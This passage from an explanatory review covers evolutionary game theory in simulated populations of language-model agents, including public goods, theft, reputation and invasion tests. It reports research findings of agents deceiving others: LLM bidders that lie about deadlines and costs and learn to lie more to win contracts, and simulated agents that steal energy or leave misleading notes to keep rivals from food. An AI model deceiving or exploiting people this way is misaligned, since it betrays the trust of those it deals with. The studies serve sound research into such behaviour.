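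Theft can persist even when agents can defend themselves. Suppose protection costs an agent 3 credits a round and blocks every theft. With one thief among 20 agents, an unprotected agent expects to lose only 0.8 credits a round, so protection isn't worth buying until there are four thieves. Stealing is profitable until about 81% of the possible victims have protection, if thieves can't tell in advance which ones do. When theft becomes rare, protected agents spend more on protection than they would lose to theft, so unprotected agents do better. The result is likely to be a mixture of thieves, protected agents and unprotected ones, and the credits spent on protection reduce the number of agents the world can support.

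How well detection deters theft depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of being caught. If each theft brings a relative gain of 8.8 credits, a fine of 50 credits makes stealing unprofitable when the system catches more than 18% of thefts. But a thief with 5 credits can pay only 5, so fines work worst on the poorest agents, which have the strongest reason to steal. Removing a thief from the population is a heavier penalty because it also loses its future children, but even that doesn't deter an agent that is about to go bankrupt anyway.

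Finally, a thief that can see balances can choose its victims. Suppose an attempt costs 12 credits and takes a fifth of the victim's balance, and the agents hold the staggered balances of 31 to 69 credits. A thief that chooses at random takes about 10 credits on average and loses about 1.5 in relative payoff. If it can find the agent with 69 credits, it takes 13.8 and gains about 2.5. Hiding the balances is enough to make this kind of theft unprofitable. A thief that can see balances can also tell which agents one more theft would kill, and when the population is full, killing one frees a place for a new agent.

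### Theft in TerraLingua

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a simulated world where language-model agents can steal, give and reproduce. Each run starts with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid. Each agent starts with 50 units of energy and can live for at most 100 time steps. It loses one unit at every step and gains energy by walking onto food. A birth uses 50 units, and the parent can give the child more. All the agents run on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

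Each agent has seven personality traits, including honesty, agreeableness and dominance, with values between −1 and 1, and an eighth for its desire to reproduce. These numbers appear in the agent's prompt along with short descriptions, and a child inherits them with random changes. If selfishness helped agents reproduce, one would expect honesty and agreeableness to fall over the generations.

The rules let an agent use its turn to take any amount of energy from another agent in its field of view, up to everything the victim has. The attempt uses no extra energy, and nothing suggests that energy is lost in the transfer. In one published log, an agent with low agreeableness (−0.83) and high dominance (0.87) took 10 units from a neighbour, as much as a typical piece of food provides, and then tried to take 20 more. The neighbour had meanwhile announced which food it was heading for. Other victims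 did respond. After one agent repeatedly took energy from another, the victim took some back and warned that it would answer further attacks. The first agent then moved away. Agents can see their neighbours' names and positions but not how much energy they have, so they can't easily pick out the richest victim.

Despite these rules, hostile acts were rare, and energy sharing was often more common than purely individualistic behaviour. The researchers attribute this to the model's training, which tends to make such systems cooperative. They had added the honesty and dominance traits partly to counteract this tendency.

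To compare conditions, the researchers had Claude models read the agents' logs and label each agent's behaviour. The food-rich world had more aggression than most others, at 0.093 aggression labels per agent, and its agents defended territory more often. An agent might announce that it had taken 20 units from another and would keep asserting its dominance in the area. Agents cooperated more in the standard food-scarce world. The researchers suggest that plentiful food relieved the pressure to survive and left agents free to defend territory.

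Agents in the food-rich world also remembered 20 steps instead of one, so food supply may not explain the whole difference in aggression. But aggression was also lower than in the food-rich world in another food-scarce world where agents had the same long memory. This makes it more likely that the food supply mattered, although there were only five runs per condition. The result conflicts with the earlier simulation in which language-model agents attacked when resources were scarce. The near-bankruptcy argument also implies more theft under scarcity, so either these agents didn't respond to the danger of starving in that way or something else in the food-rich world outweighed it.

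Agents in TerraLingua can leave written notes on the grid for others to read. When the researchers made the notes invisible once they were written, agents took energy from each other far more often than in any other condition, and aggression was also highest, at 0.12 labels per agent. According to the researchers, agents without shared records couldn't build up cooperative arrangements and fell back on direct competition.

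Notes could also be a way of taking from others. One agent left a note warning that food was sparse in the south. According to its recorded reasoning, it wanted the others to stay away so that it would have a clear path. Writing the note used none of its energy. A count of thefts would miss this kind of taking, because no energy moved from one agent to another.

It is unclear whether selection contributed to any of these differences. The paper reports no analysis of whether the inherited traits shifted. The food-rich populations also lasted only 419 steps on average, little more than four full lifetimes, so selection had few generations in which to act. The populations with invisible notes lasted longest, at 2,251 steps on average. Selfish variants may have spread during that time, but the model may also have behaved differently from the start because it had no notes to read. Mutation makes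 any trend harder to see, because each trait has a 50% chance of changing at every birth, typically by about 0.3, which is large on a scale from −1 to 1.

Others could use the published data to apply the Price equation to a trait such as agreeableness in each world. They should also check whether disagreeable agents steal more, because if the model largely ignores the numbers in its prompt, selection on theft would leave those numbers unchanged.

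### Winning contracts by lying

An agent can win a prize by lying, without taking anything from a rival's balance. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) set up 50 bidding scenarios in which two agents compete for one contract. Each bidder has a private profile that lists its true abilities, costs and working time. In one scenario, a client wants a website within 14 days for at most 5,000 dollars. A junior developer can do it cheaply but needs 21 days, while a senior one can finish in ten but charges at least 6,500 dollars. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say. A separate auditor, also GPT-4o, compares their statements with the private profiles but does not affect the result.

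One bidder then reflects on a session of five rounds and rewrites its own instructions once. In the setting where the instructions didn't mention deception, GPT-5 won 6% of contracts before the rewrite and 48% afterwards, and the share of its turns that contained a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%. All six models tested won more often after the rewrite and lied in a larger share of their turns.

The models were already lying before they had any chance to adapt. GPT-5 made at least one false claim in 94% of its sessions, and the lowest figure for any model was 84%. The rewrite therefore did more to increase the density of deception than to introduce it. The extra wins may not all have come at the rival's expense. Before the rewrite, no model won more than 12% of contracts in either bidder's position. Two bidders would average 50% if the client always chose one of them, so the client seems to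 have often accepted neither offer.

Ying and colleagues' experiment shows that a single agent can learn to win by lying more. They call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but the experiment doesn't test this in Maynard Smith and Price's sense, because it has no population or copying and doesn't measure how a rare honest bidder would fare among liars. The results for bidders told to compete honestly don't settle how honest bidders would fare either, because these bidders still made false claims in roughly 40% of their turns in some cases. Some of them won often, and Gemini won every contract in a smaller test.

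The researchers also took strategies that agents had developed in one scenario and tested them in nine others. Gemini and Qwen bidders that had been encouraged to deceive won all nine, while Qwen's honesty-guided strategy won 67%. A deceptive bidder can promise to meet any deadline, whether the job is a website or catering, but an honest bidder has to find real strengths that suit the new client. This part of the study used only ten scenarios and three models.

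Lying in this arena has no equivalent of C, the harm a Hawk suffers when it loses a fight in the Hawk-Dove game. The client can't check the claims, the auditor imposes no penalty, and a bidder that wins with an impossible deadline never has to meet it. The rules would therefore favour lying in an evolving population even if the models had started out honest. If both bidders learned to lie equally well, neither would have an advantage, but a bidder that stopped lying would lose contracts.

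A penalty for lying would make the arena a better test. If a contract is worth 10 credits and a lie raises the chance of winning it by 40 percentage points, the lie is worth 4 credits on average. A fine of 40 credits would make that lie unprofitable if the system caught more than one lie in ten. The auditor already compares every statement with the bidder's private profile, so an experimenter could have it check a random sample of bids and vary the sample size between runs.

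## When helping others pays

In a population of fixed size, an agent that gives credits to random others has fewer offspring as a result, no matter how much the others gain. Helping can spread only if enough of the benefit returns to the helper or reaches agents that carry the same variant. That amount depends on the rules for sharing, placing offspring and remembering past behaviour.

### Paying into a shared pool

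A public good is a benefit that someone produces at a private cost and that a whole group shares, including members who paid nothing. In the standard model, agents form groups of G, and each member can pay c credits into a pool. The system multiplies the pool by m and divides it equally among all G members. A contributor gets back only its own fraction of what it put in, so its net return is

mc/G − c

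Each groupmate gains mc/G from a contribution, whether or not they contribute themselves. In a large population that forms its groups at random, contributors and non-contributors have the same average number of contributors among their groupmates, so whether contributing spreads depends only on the contributor's net return.

| Multiplier | The group's total | The contributor | Selection in a large population |
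|---|---|---|---|
| m at or below 1 | Does not grow | Loses | Against contributing |
| m between 1 and G | Grows | Loses | Against contributing, though all would be richer if all contributed |
| m above G | Grows | Gains | For contributing |

Suppose each contribution c is 10 credits, the multiplier m is 3, and a group has five members. Each contribution becomes 30 credits, split equally, so the contributor gets 6 back and loses 4, while each groupmate gains 6. If all five contribute, each gains 20 credits. If one stops, it gains 24 and the others gain 14 each. Non-contributors therefore leave more offspring, until eventually nobody contributes and the gains disappear.

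In groups of two, the same contribution returns 15 credits to each member, so the contributor gains 5 and its partner 15. Contributing spreads even though a partner that pays nothing finishes 10 credits ahead of the contributor, because that partner would have had 5 more credits if it had paid too. *Public goods games*, on the game-theory website EvoLudo, calls this by-product mutualism. The contribution would spread even if the partner received nothing from it, so it does not meet the definition of cooperative behaviour. An experimenter who sees agents paying into a pool should compare m with G before concluding that they have evolved to cooperate.

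The invented world has a fixed inflow of 300 credits a round, so a pool with a multiplier of 3 also needs a rule that creates 20 new credits for every 10 paid in. If every agent contributed 10 credits a round, each would gain 20, twice its upkeep, and the population would grow without limit. If each contributed 1 credit, each would gain 2, and the carrying capacity would rise from 30 agents to 300/(10 − 2), or about 37. In groups of five, an agent that stopped contributing its 1 credit would save only 0.4 credits a round more than the rest. At that rate it would need about 125 rounds to save the 50 credits for a child, so in a short run the contributors could look stable while slowly losing to agents that don't contribute.

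### Thresholds in a small population

With 20 agents, a multiplier above G may not be enough, because a contributor's groupmates make up a noticeable part of its competition. Each of the other N − 1 agents has a chance of (G − 1)/(N − 1) of being in the contributor's group and receiving mc/G. Subtracting that average gain from the contributor's own return gives the change in its relative payoff:

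(mc/G) · (N − G)/(N − 1) − c

Selection therefore favours contributing only if

m > G(N − 1)/(N − G)

For 20 agents in groups of five, the threshold is 95/15, or 6.33. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) derives the same payoff difference by averaging over every group that could form, and finds that it doesn't depend on how many agents already contribute.

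Suppose m is 6. A contributor pays 10 credits and gets 12 back, so it is 2 credits richer than if it had kept them. But its four groupmates gain 48 credits between them, an average of about 2.5 across the 19 other agents, so the contributor falls behind their average. An experimenter using the large-population rule would expect contributing to spread, but it would decline.

| Group size | Very large population | 30 agents | 20 agents |
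|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.07 | 2.11 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.8 | 6.33 |
| 10 | 10 | 14.5 | 19 |
| Everyone | Never | Never | Never |

In the last row the whole population shares one pool, so N − G is zero and selection never favours contributing, whatever the multiplier. If 20 agents share a pool with a multiplier of 100, a contribution of 10 brings every agent 50 credits. The contributor nets 40 and the others gain 50, so the others are more likely to become parents. A tool that raises everyone's income equally has this problem, even if the population would starve without it. Competition between populations could change the outcome, for instance if the experimenter ran many worlds and restocked those that died out with agents from the survivors.

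### When a thinning population shrinks its groups

These thresholds assume that every group is full. *Evolutionary games and population dynamics* (Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli, 2006) models groups that can have empty places. Payoffs set the birth rate, so the population grows when its members contribute and shrinks when they don't. When the population is sparse, groups are smaller and each contributor gets back a larger fraction of its contribution.

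The effect can be large. Suppose groups have five places, c is 10, m is 3, and an agent alone in its group neither gains nor loses. A contributor then loses about 2.1 credits on average if other agents fill three quarters of the other four places, and gains about 2 if they fill a quarter. It breaks even when they fill about 54%.

Contributors and non-contributors can then regulate each other's numbers and coexist, even at multipliers well below the number of places in a group. When the world is crowded, non-contributors spread, the pools shrink, births fall and the population thins out. Groups become smaller until contributing is advantageous again, and the contributors' wealth then lets the population recover.

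The feedback can also fail. In a corrigendum published the same year, Hauert and colleagues placed the limit for stable coexistence at

m = G(G^(1/(G−1)) − 1)

The lower limit on the multiplier is about 2.77 for groups with eight places and 3.04 for twelve. For five places it is 2.48, so the multiplier of 3 would be enough. In a narrow range just below the limit, the two types can rise and fall in repeating cycles, and below that range the population dies out. Even above the limit, a population that starts out very sparse or with too many non-contributors may not recover.

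Strictly speaking, when the population is small, contributing spreads because of the contributor's own return, as it does in groups of two. An experimenter can accidentally remove this effect by keeping the population at 20 or by always filling groups to five. Preserving the effect requires letting the population shrink, and a small population can die out by chance.

In a two-player game, groups can't shrink, but sparseness helps cooperators in another way. Zhang and Hui (2011), in *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Invasion of Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that a harsh environment with high mortality can let cooperators invade, because players who meet in a sparse population are more closely related. Cooperators still had to meet each other more often than they would by chance.

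### Sharing with relatives and neighbours

If the members of a group tend to carry the same variant, part of what a contributor gives away returns to its own variant. A contributor loses c(1 − m/G) after getting its own share back, and its groupmates gain (G − 1)mc/G between them. Putting these into Hamilton's rule gives the relatedness that groupmates need when all agents compete for the same births:

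r > (G − m) / (m(G − 1))

In groups of five, relatedness r has to exceed one sixth with a multiplier of 3, 0.375 with a multiplier of 2, and about 0.58 with a multiplier of 1.5. If groupmates also compete with each other for births, effective relatedness replaces r and the condition is harder to meet.

Fixed neighbourhoods can produce this relatedness without the experimenter sorting the agents. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) describes a public goods game on a grid, with selection of intermediate strength. Contributors survived once the multiplier exceeded 3.74, well below the group size, but eliminated the non-contributors only when it exceeded 5.49. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (2026) calculates that the multiplier needed is lower when each agent belongs to fewer groups. As that number grows, the network becomes more like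 a well-mixed population, and the threshold approaches the well-mixed value.

In a simulation where parents evolved to feed their young, Taylor-Davies and colleagues tested what happens when the return on sharing changes. An agent starts life with 65 units of energy. It loses 0.1 at every step and 1 more for every action, and it dies when its energy falls below zero. A plant provides 20 units, and an agent can store up to 200. Reproducing requires at least 85 and uses 30. Agents younger than 100 steps are infants and can't reproduce.

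An infant that acts at every step uses 110 units before adulthood, 45 more than it was born with, so it needs three meals. A parent with 150 units can provide three meals, each using 20 units plus the usual energy for acting, and still have enough to reproduce. When the population is at its limit of 2,500, no agent can reproduce, so surplus energy is even less useful to the parent.

Each child inherits a copy of its parent's neural network with small random changes, so relatedness between them is close to 1. Feeding should therefore spread whenever the child gains more fitness than the parent loses. To raise the child's gain, the researchers made infancy harder in one of three ways: infants got less energy from each plant, their attempts to eat sometimes failed, or their attempts to move sometimes failed. They ran each setting 20 times for 500,000 steps and estimated the benefit of feeding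 as the percentage by which fed infants outlived unfed ones.

Agents fed each other more in worlds where the estimated benefit was larger. Across all the runs, the benefit accounted for about 25% of the variation in the logarithm of the amount of feeding and about 12% of the variation in the logarithm of selectivity, which measures how strongly agents favoured their own offspring. The researchers calculated selectivity as the share of meals that went to offspring minus the share of encounters that were with offspring. Without this subtraction, parents that merely stayed close to their children would have looked selective. The amount of feeding and its selectivity were much more closely linked, with one accounting for 71% of the variation in the other.

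The estimated benefit may be too high, because an infant that survives longer has more time to be fed. Fed infants would therefore tend to outlive unfed ones even if the food did little for them. Comparing the experimental settings gives better evidence than comparing lifespans, because the researchers chose the settings in advance. The estimated benefit was higher in settings where infancy was harder.

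The researchers then took away the two things that could direct food to relatives. In one set of runs, agents could no longer tell which infants were their own. In another, each newborn appeared on a random tile instead of next to its parent. Both changes weakened the link between benefit and feeding. Random birthplaces had a considerably larger effect, partly because an agent can feed only the neighbour it is facing, so a parent can't feed a child that appears on the far side of the map.

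Keeping families together favoured helping in this world, unlike in the standard models of limited dispersal. One likely reason is that births were possible as long as the population was below 2,500, so a surviving child did not have to take a sibling's place. Parents could also direct food to their own infants, whereas help in the standard models goes to the whole group.

### Sparing a common stock

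Restraint in using a common pool is also a public good, because an agent that leaves some of the stock to regrow bears the loss alone, while everyone can take what grows. In the earlier example, ten agents draw on a stock that grows by a quarter each round. A unit that one agent spares becomes 1.25 units in the next round. If the ten then share it equally, the agent that spared it gets back an eighth of a unit.

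If the ten agents are the whole population, leaving the unit to grow for longer doesn't make selection favour sparing it. After 11 untouched rounds the unit has grown to more than 11, so the share received by the agent that spared it exceeds what that agent gave up. But the other nine receive the same share and gave up nothing, so an agent that takes the unit at once still does better than one that spares it. When the whole population shares one pool, as here, selection never favours contributing.

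Selection can favour restraint if the population has many such pools and the agents at each are relatives. The neighbours' relatedness to the agent has to exceed 0.78 if they take the spared unit in the next round, but 0.34 is enough if they leave it for four rounds. This may be why some of Hamon and colleagues' foragers, whose offspring appeared beside them, spared patches of food. If the offspring had appeared at random places, the foragers would have been saving food for unrelated agents.

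Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, presented at the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems in 2026, built a common pool for ten agents, framed as a lake with fish. Each agent chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and its catch is

catch = α × effort × stock

where α is the efficiency of fishing. An agent that fishes four times as hard therefore also gets four times as much of any fish that others spare. After the harvest, a remaining stock S grows by

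growth = r · S · (1 − S/K)

K is the largest stock the lake can hold, and r here is the growth rate, not relatedness. The stock grows fastest when the lake is half full. With K at 100, the lake can supply at most 5 fish a round in the researchers' harsh setting (r = 0.2) and 15 in their rich one (r = 0.6). Each agent must eat a fixed amount every round and starves when its savings run out.

The researchers first tested the lake with simple rule-based agents, which copy the effort, monitoring and beliefs of better-off agents. All ten agents share the lake and those that fish harder get richer, so copying spreads heavy fishing. Fines counteract this. Each agent may check one random peer and fine it for taking more than the group's agreed limit, though fining also leaves the punisher worse off. If agents check with probability q and then fine with probability s, an overfisher expects to lose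 at most qs times the fine. With a fine of 10 and both probabilities at a half, that is at most 2.5 fish a round, so an agent still gains by exceeding the limit by more than that. When the researchers switched off punishment after 15 rounds, the fish ran out faster.

Groups of altruistic rule-based agents outlasted selfish groups in the harsh setting. In the rich setting, selfish groups did better because altruists caught too little and starved. These comparisons are between whole groups, so they don't show whether a restrained agent would leave more copies than a greedy one at the same lake.

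The language-model agents decided what to do after reading about their peers' results, rather than by copying strategies, and there were no births. Each round, they proposed and voted on a group norm. The researchers gave each agent a short starting belief, selfish or altruistic, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations". They tested seven models with ten runs per condition, each of at most 50 rounds, and counted a society as collapsed when the fish ran low or the first agent starved.

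In the harsh setting, societies built on the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) survived longer when they started altruistic, while those built on smaller models collapsed early whatever their starting beliefs. Across all seven models, starting beliefs made no significant difference in that setting. In the rich setting, DeepSeek-R1 societies often lasted close to the full 50 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o societies typically ended at around 30, regardless of their starting beliefs. The researchers attribute this to a more conservative or altruistic bias in those two models, so restraint could starve a society even in the rich setting.

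The researchers also removed parts of the system. Societies survived for 16 rounds on average with neither voting nor information about their peers' success, 18 with only the information, and 27 with only voting. Voting alone worked best for selfish societies, which lasted 38 rounds, longer than some with the full system. The researchers suggest that agents who can see which of their peers are doing well may imitate short-term winners. In a shared lake, those are often the ones that overfish. An evolution experiment that copied the richest agents would build the same imitation into its reproduction rule.

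### Favours that come back

Agents can also benefit from helping strangers if others reward them for it. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tests this with a donor game, in which one agent can give some of its resources to another, which receives twice the amount. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds, alternating between giving and receiving. They never meet the same agent twice, so a recipient can't repay its donor. The six agents with the most resources survive into the next generation, and six new ones join them. The experiment lasts ten generations.

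The game is strongly positive-sum. If every donor gave everything, the average agent would finish with 30,720 units. But giving to a randomly chosen agent lowers the donor's relative standing, so generosity can be selected only if it brings in larger donations later.

For this reason, donors can see how much the recipient gave in its previous turn, how much that agent's recipient gave before that, and so on for up to three rounds. The standard theory of such reputations considers agents that help only those with a good record. This strategy is stable against agents that never help if

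qb > c

where q is the probability of knowing the recipient's record. When each donated unit becomes two, q has to exceed a half. With a multiplier of 1.5 it has to exceed two thirds, and with 3 only one third. After the first round, donors in this game always see at least the recipient's last donation, so the condition holds for all three multipliers. That may explain why the researchers found the same pattern of results when they changed the multiplier from 2 to 1.5 or 3. In this range, the size of the return on sharing mattered less than the model.

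Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became richer over the generations, while those of GPT-4o agents became poorer in all five runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little lasting change, and several of its runs improved and then crashed. Cooperation took hold in only three of the five Claude runs. The average first-generation donation was 50%, 53% or 54% in those three, and 44% or 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society ends in mutual refusal if its initial generosity is below some threshold, though five runs give little evidence of where that threshold lies.

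The strategy of a randomly chosen Claude agent in the first generation opened with a donation of 40%, while one from the tenth opened with 62% and added detailed rules for treating generous and stingy recipients. In the sampled GPT-4o strategies, the opening donation fell from 20% to 6%.

The design can't show that selection favoured generosity in one model and selfishness in the other, because new agents don't inherit a strategy from a single parent. They read the advice of all six survivors, with their scores, and write their own version. If Claude tends to make the advice more generous when rewriting it, and GPT-4o tends to make it less generous, the two societies would drift apart even if survival were random. The researchers report signs of this. In the best run of each model, new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, and new GPT-4o agents were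 often less generous.

There are also signs of selection. Vallinder and Hughes compared the donations of agents that survived with those of agents that didn't. In the best Claude run, survival favoured increasingly generous agents in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. They describe the effect in the Claude run as quite weak and acknowledge that, to rule out a bias in the rewriting, they would need to compare new agents' strategies against a fixed background population. A neutral run, which keeps the copying and rewriting but picks survivors at random, would also help, but they did not include one.

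Pilgrim and colleagues say they included a neutral run in their arithmetic market because of this gap. Average accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in that run, although the change was not statistically significant with ten repeats. A drift of that size in donations could account for much of what happened in the donor game.

The two experiments also differ in what the agents knew about the rules. Vallinder and Hughes told their agents that the goal was to finish with as much as possible and that the best-performing half would survive. A model could work out a cooperative strategy from that description, or recall one from its training, before any selection took place.

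The option to punish helped only one of the models. In one variant, donors could spend x units to destroy 2x of the recipient's units. Among 12 agents, punishing at this rate benefits the punisher only if it changes how others behave. Claude societies grew richer with this option and used it in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

Reputation also has to include enough detail to show whether a refusal to help was justified. Agents that help indiscriminately can become common by chance, as Mice do among Retaliators, which lets agents that never help return. A donor that refuses an undeserving recipient should therefore keep its good reputation. Judging this requires knowing how the recipient treated others and what those others had done. When the researchers showed donors only one round of history instead of three, cooperation in Claude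 societies grew less, and Gemini's small gains disappeared.

Later studies have changed the game instead of repeating it with the missing control. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gives self-interested agents public gossip in a donation game where no pair meets twice, so a donor benefits only if others hear of its generosity. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Dissanayake, De Silva and colleagues, 2025) uses a shared restaurant bill, where each diner can order something expensive and leave the rest of the table to pay most of the price. This resembles a public goods game in reverse. Eight agents in two groups compared their results and could adopt a more successful agent's strategy. They moved towards cooperation under explicit and increasing punishment. The researchers call the study preliminary.

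Returning a favour is simpler when the same agents meet repeatedly, because each can respond directly to what the other did. Willis and colleagues found consistent cooperative biases in both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, according to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which extends the protocol to four newer models. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, used the same game with 50 GPT-4o agents. The agents' strategies were prompts in English, French or Hindi, which the researchers copied and mutated over 100 generations. Cooperation persisted in every language and every network of contacts, though its stability depended heavily on the network. In the donor game, where agents never met the same partner twice and so could not return a favour directly,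 GPT-4o's generosity declined in every run.

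## Testing the rules before the run

Changing the rules can reverse a result even with the same model, as the two sets of GPT-4o results suggest. Before paying for any model calls, an experimenter can learn much of what a set of rules allows by replacing the agents with short scripts that behave in a fixed way.

### The invasion test

In an invasion test, the experimenter places one agent of one variant in a population of another and counts the offspring each variant leaves. The test needs two scripts, one selfish and one cooperative, and the experimenter tries each as the lone newcomer.

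```
write a selfish script and a cooperative script
for each of the two scripts:
    repeat 1,000 times:
        put one agent with this script among 19 with the other
        run the world until the next 20 births
        count the lone agent's offspring
    average the 1,000 counts
```

If the two scripts did equally well, the lone agent would leave one copy on average, because 20 agents share 20 births. An average clearly above one means the newcomer can invade.

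In the earlier shared pool, agents are placed in random groups of five, and the system triples their contributions of 10 credits. If only one agent doesn't contribute, it gains 24 credits. Its four groupmates gain 14 each and the 15 agents in other groups gain 20 each, so the others average 18.7. In the reverse test, only one agent contributes, and it loses 4 credits. Its groupmates gain 6 each and everyone else gains nothing, so the others average 1.3.

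If every agent held 50 credits beforehand and the experimenter draws the 20 parents in proportion to their balances, the lone non-contributor can expect 1.07 offspring and the lone contributor 0.90. Non-contributors are also 5.3 credits ahead of contributors at every mixture in between, so the rules alone favour selfishness. If language-model agents stopped contributing under these rules, the result would be weak evidence about the model. Continued contributions after many generations would be more informative, because something other than income would have to sustain them, such as a bias in how the model rewrites prompts.

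The thousand repeats are necessary because the result of a single run is mostly luck. Even with the advantage, the lone non-contributor leaves no offspring in about a third of runs. Its expected number of offspring is 1.07, and it takes nearly 800 runs for that average to be two standard errors above one. If ordinary income just covers upkeep and the agents play ten rounds between births, the expected number rises to 1.21 and about 100 runs are enough. Scripts make no model calls, so either number of runs takes little compute.

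Together, the two tests have four possible results.

| Lone selfish agent | Lone cooperative agent | What the rules favour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invades | Fails | Selfishness, at any starting mixture | The pool above |
| Fails | Invades | Cooperation, at any starting mixture | The same pool with a multiplier above 6.33 |
| Fails | Fails | Whichever type is common | A pool whose groups stay together, described below |
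| Invades | Invades | A lasting mixture | Hawks and doves, with a prize of 10 and a loss of 40 |

A small change to the pool moves it from the first row to the third. Groups now stay together for ten rounds, and the cooperative script contributes in the first round and continues only while all its groupmates contributed in the round before. A lone non-contributor earns 24 credits in the first round and nothing afterwards, because its group stops contributing, while the cooperators average 161 over the ten rounds. A lone cooperator loses 4 credits in the first round and then stops contributing, while the non-contributors average 1.3, so neither type can invade the other.

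In such a world, the experimenter also needs to test mixtures of cooperators and non-contributors. With the numbers above, cooperators do better than non-contributors only if at least ten of the 20 agents cooperate, because when fewer do, they rarely end up in a group without a non-contributor. A run would probably end in selfishness if it starts with eight cooperators and in cooperation if it starts with 12.

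### Drawing a map of outcomes

An experimenter can map outcomes by repeating the invasion test while varying two settings. For a study of selfishness, useful settings are the return on contributing and the net gain from theft. In the map below, groups stay together for ten rounds. The cooperative script is the conditional contributor and never steals. The selfish script never contributes and robs one random agent each round. The net gain is how many credits each theft moves the thief ahead of the others' average, and it was 8.8 in the earlier example of stealing. The calculation assumes nobody runs out of credits during the ten rounds.

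| Net gain per theft | Multiplier 1.5 | Multiplier 2 | Multiplier 3 | Multiplier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (fines exceed the gain) | Cooperative | Cooperative | Cooperative | Cooperative |
| 2 | Whichever is common | Whichever is common | Whichever is common | Whichever is common |
| 5 | Selfish | Whichever is common | Whichever is common | Whichever is common |
| 8.8 | Selfish | Selfish | Whichever is common | Whichever is common |
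| 15 | Selfish | Selfish | Selfish | Whichever is common |

In the cells marked "Selfish" or "Cooperative", the rules alone determine which of the two scripts wins. The other cells are more useful for an expensive run, because the starting mixture, chance and the agents' behaviour can all affect the outcome. With a multiplier of 3 and a gain of 2 per theft, cooperators pull ahead if they make up at least 14 of the 20 agents. A run that starts with 13 or 14 cooperators is close to balanced, so a small change in the agents' behaviour can change the outcome.

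Before the run, the experimenter should write down what the map predicts, because without a prediction a researcher could explain any result afterwards. For the balanced cell, the prediction should include the tipping point and the direction in which each starting mixture should move. A few runs in the closed cells are also worthwhile. If language-model agents stay generous where theft brings 15 credits and the multiplier is 1.5, then either selection has had too little time or the model's habits are stronger than the incentives.

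The map covers only the two scripts the experimenter wrote. Suppose a third script contributes like a cooperator but also steals. Its groupmates respond only to missing contributions, so they would keep contributing, and the script could invade cooperators wherever theft brings any net gain. An experimenter should therefore test each action both separately and in combination, and should expect a language model to find combinations that nobody scripted.

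### The objection to tuning

Choosing a setting where either side can win is also a design decision, and it can mislead. If most realistic settings favour selfishness, a study run only at the balance point will make the agents' character look more important than it is. A result from one balanced setting also doesn't show how far the rules would have to change to reverse it.

Pilgrim and colleagues did something similar in their arithmetic market. They chose five-digit numbers because accuracy in a pilot was close to 50%, which left room for it to rise or fall, though it was 37% at the start of the main experiment. They also used a pilot to set the mutation instruction, the population size and the number of rounds. Because they disclosed this, readers can see where they made choices, but not what would have happened under others.

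A sweep, which repeats the experiment across the whole range of a setting, answers more of the objection. It shows where selfishness wins, where cooperation wins and where the boundaries lie, so readers can judge which part of the range resembles the world they care about. The designer still chooses the range, and that choice can change each outcome's share of the map. Half of the 20 cells in the map above favour whichever type is common, but adding a row for a net gain of 25 would add four cells where selfishness wins and lower that share to 10 in 24. The boundaries would not move, so they are better to report than the share of cells.

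The price of model calls limits sweeps. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Why Are We Moral?* that one full run of their simulation costs about 38 dollars. At that rate, ten runs in each of 20 cells would cost about 7,600 dollars. A cheaper plan is to sweep the whole range with scripted agents and use language-model agents only in a few cells on both sides of each boundary.

### Hunter-gatherers with moral types

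Zhou and colleagues' study, presented at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2026, simulates prehistoric hunter-gatherers. They live on health points, which they get by gathering plants and hunting, and they can also share points, rob, fight, talk and have children. Each run starts with eight agents, two of each of four types described in their prompts. Universal agents care about everyone, reciprocal agents about those who care back, kin-focused agents about relatives, and selfish agents only about themselves. Children inherit their parent's type without mutation.

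The researchers ran the simulation 20 times for 80 steps, mostly with GPT-5-mini, and recorded which types were still alive at the end. Universal agents survived in 12 runs, reciprocal agents in 10, kin-focused agents in 8 and selfish agents in 4. The researchers conclude that selection favours cooperation and that selfishness is "strongly disfavoured" in every setting.

The totals fit this better than the separate settings do. In the eight baseline runs, the selfish and reciprocal types each survived twice. In each of two other settings, scarce food and less time for agents to talk, the selfish type survived in one run of four and the kin-focused type in none. With two founders per type and four runs in each of those settings, luck could easily produce differences of this size. The researchers also ran simulations in which all the founders shared one type, but they don't use them to measure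 how often a pair of founders leaves no surviving descendants by chance.

The hunting and sharing rules might have given another result, since some of them, taken alone, favour selfishness. According to the prompts, whoever strikes the final blow receives all of the prey's points and decides whether to share them. Suppose that four agents hunt an animal worth 13 points, that each is equally likely to finish it, and that three always share equally while one never does. The one that never shares averages 5.7 points per hunt and the others 2.4 each. Robbery between agents of equal strength also gains the robber 0.8 points on average, because an attempt uses 1 point and takes 3 if it succeeds, which happens 60% of the time.

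Other rules work against the selfish type. A birth uses 10 of the parent's points, but the child starts with only 3. Zhou and colleagues write that a newborn can't survive this gap without gifts, usually from its parent, yet their prompt tells selfish agents not to help their children. Founders die of old age after about ten steps, so a type can reach step 80 only through its descendants. Some selfish lineages did, so their young must have found food or received help from someone else. Even so, the rules put the selfish type at a severe disadvantage before any agent made a moral choice.

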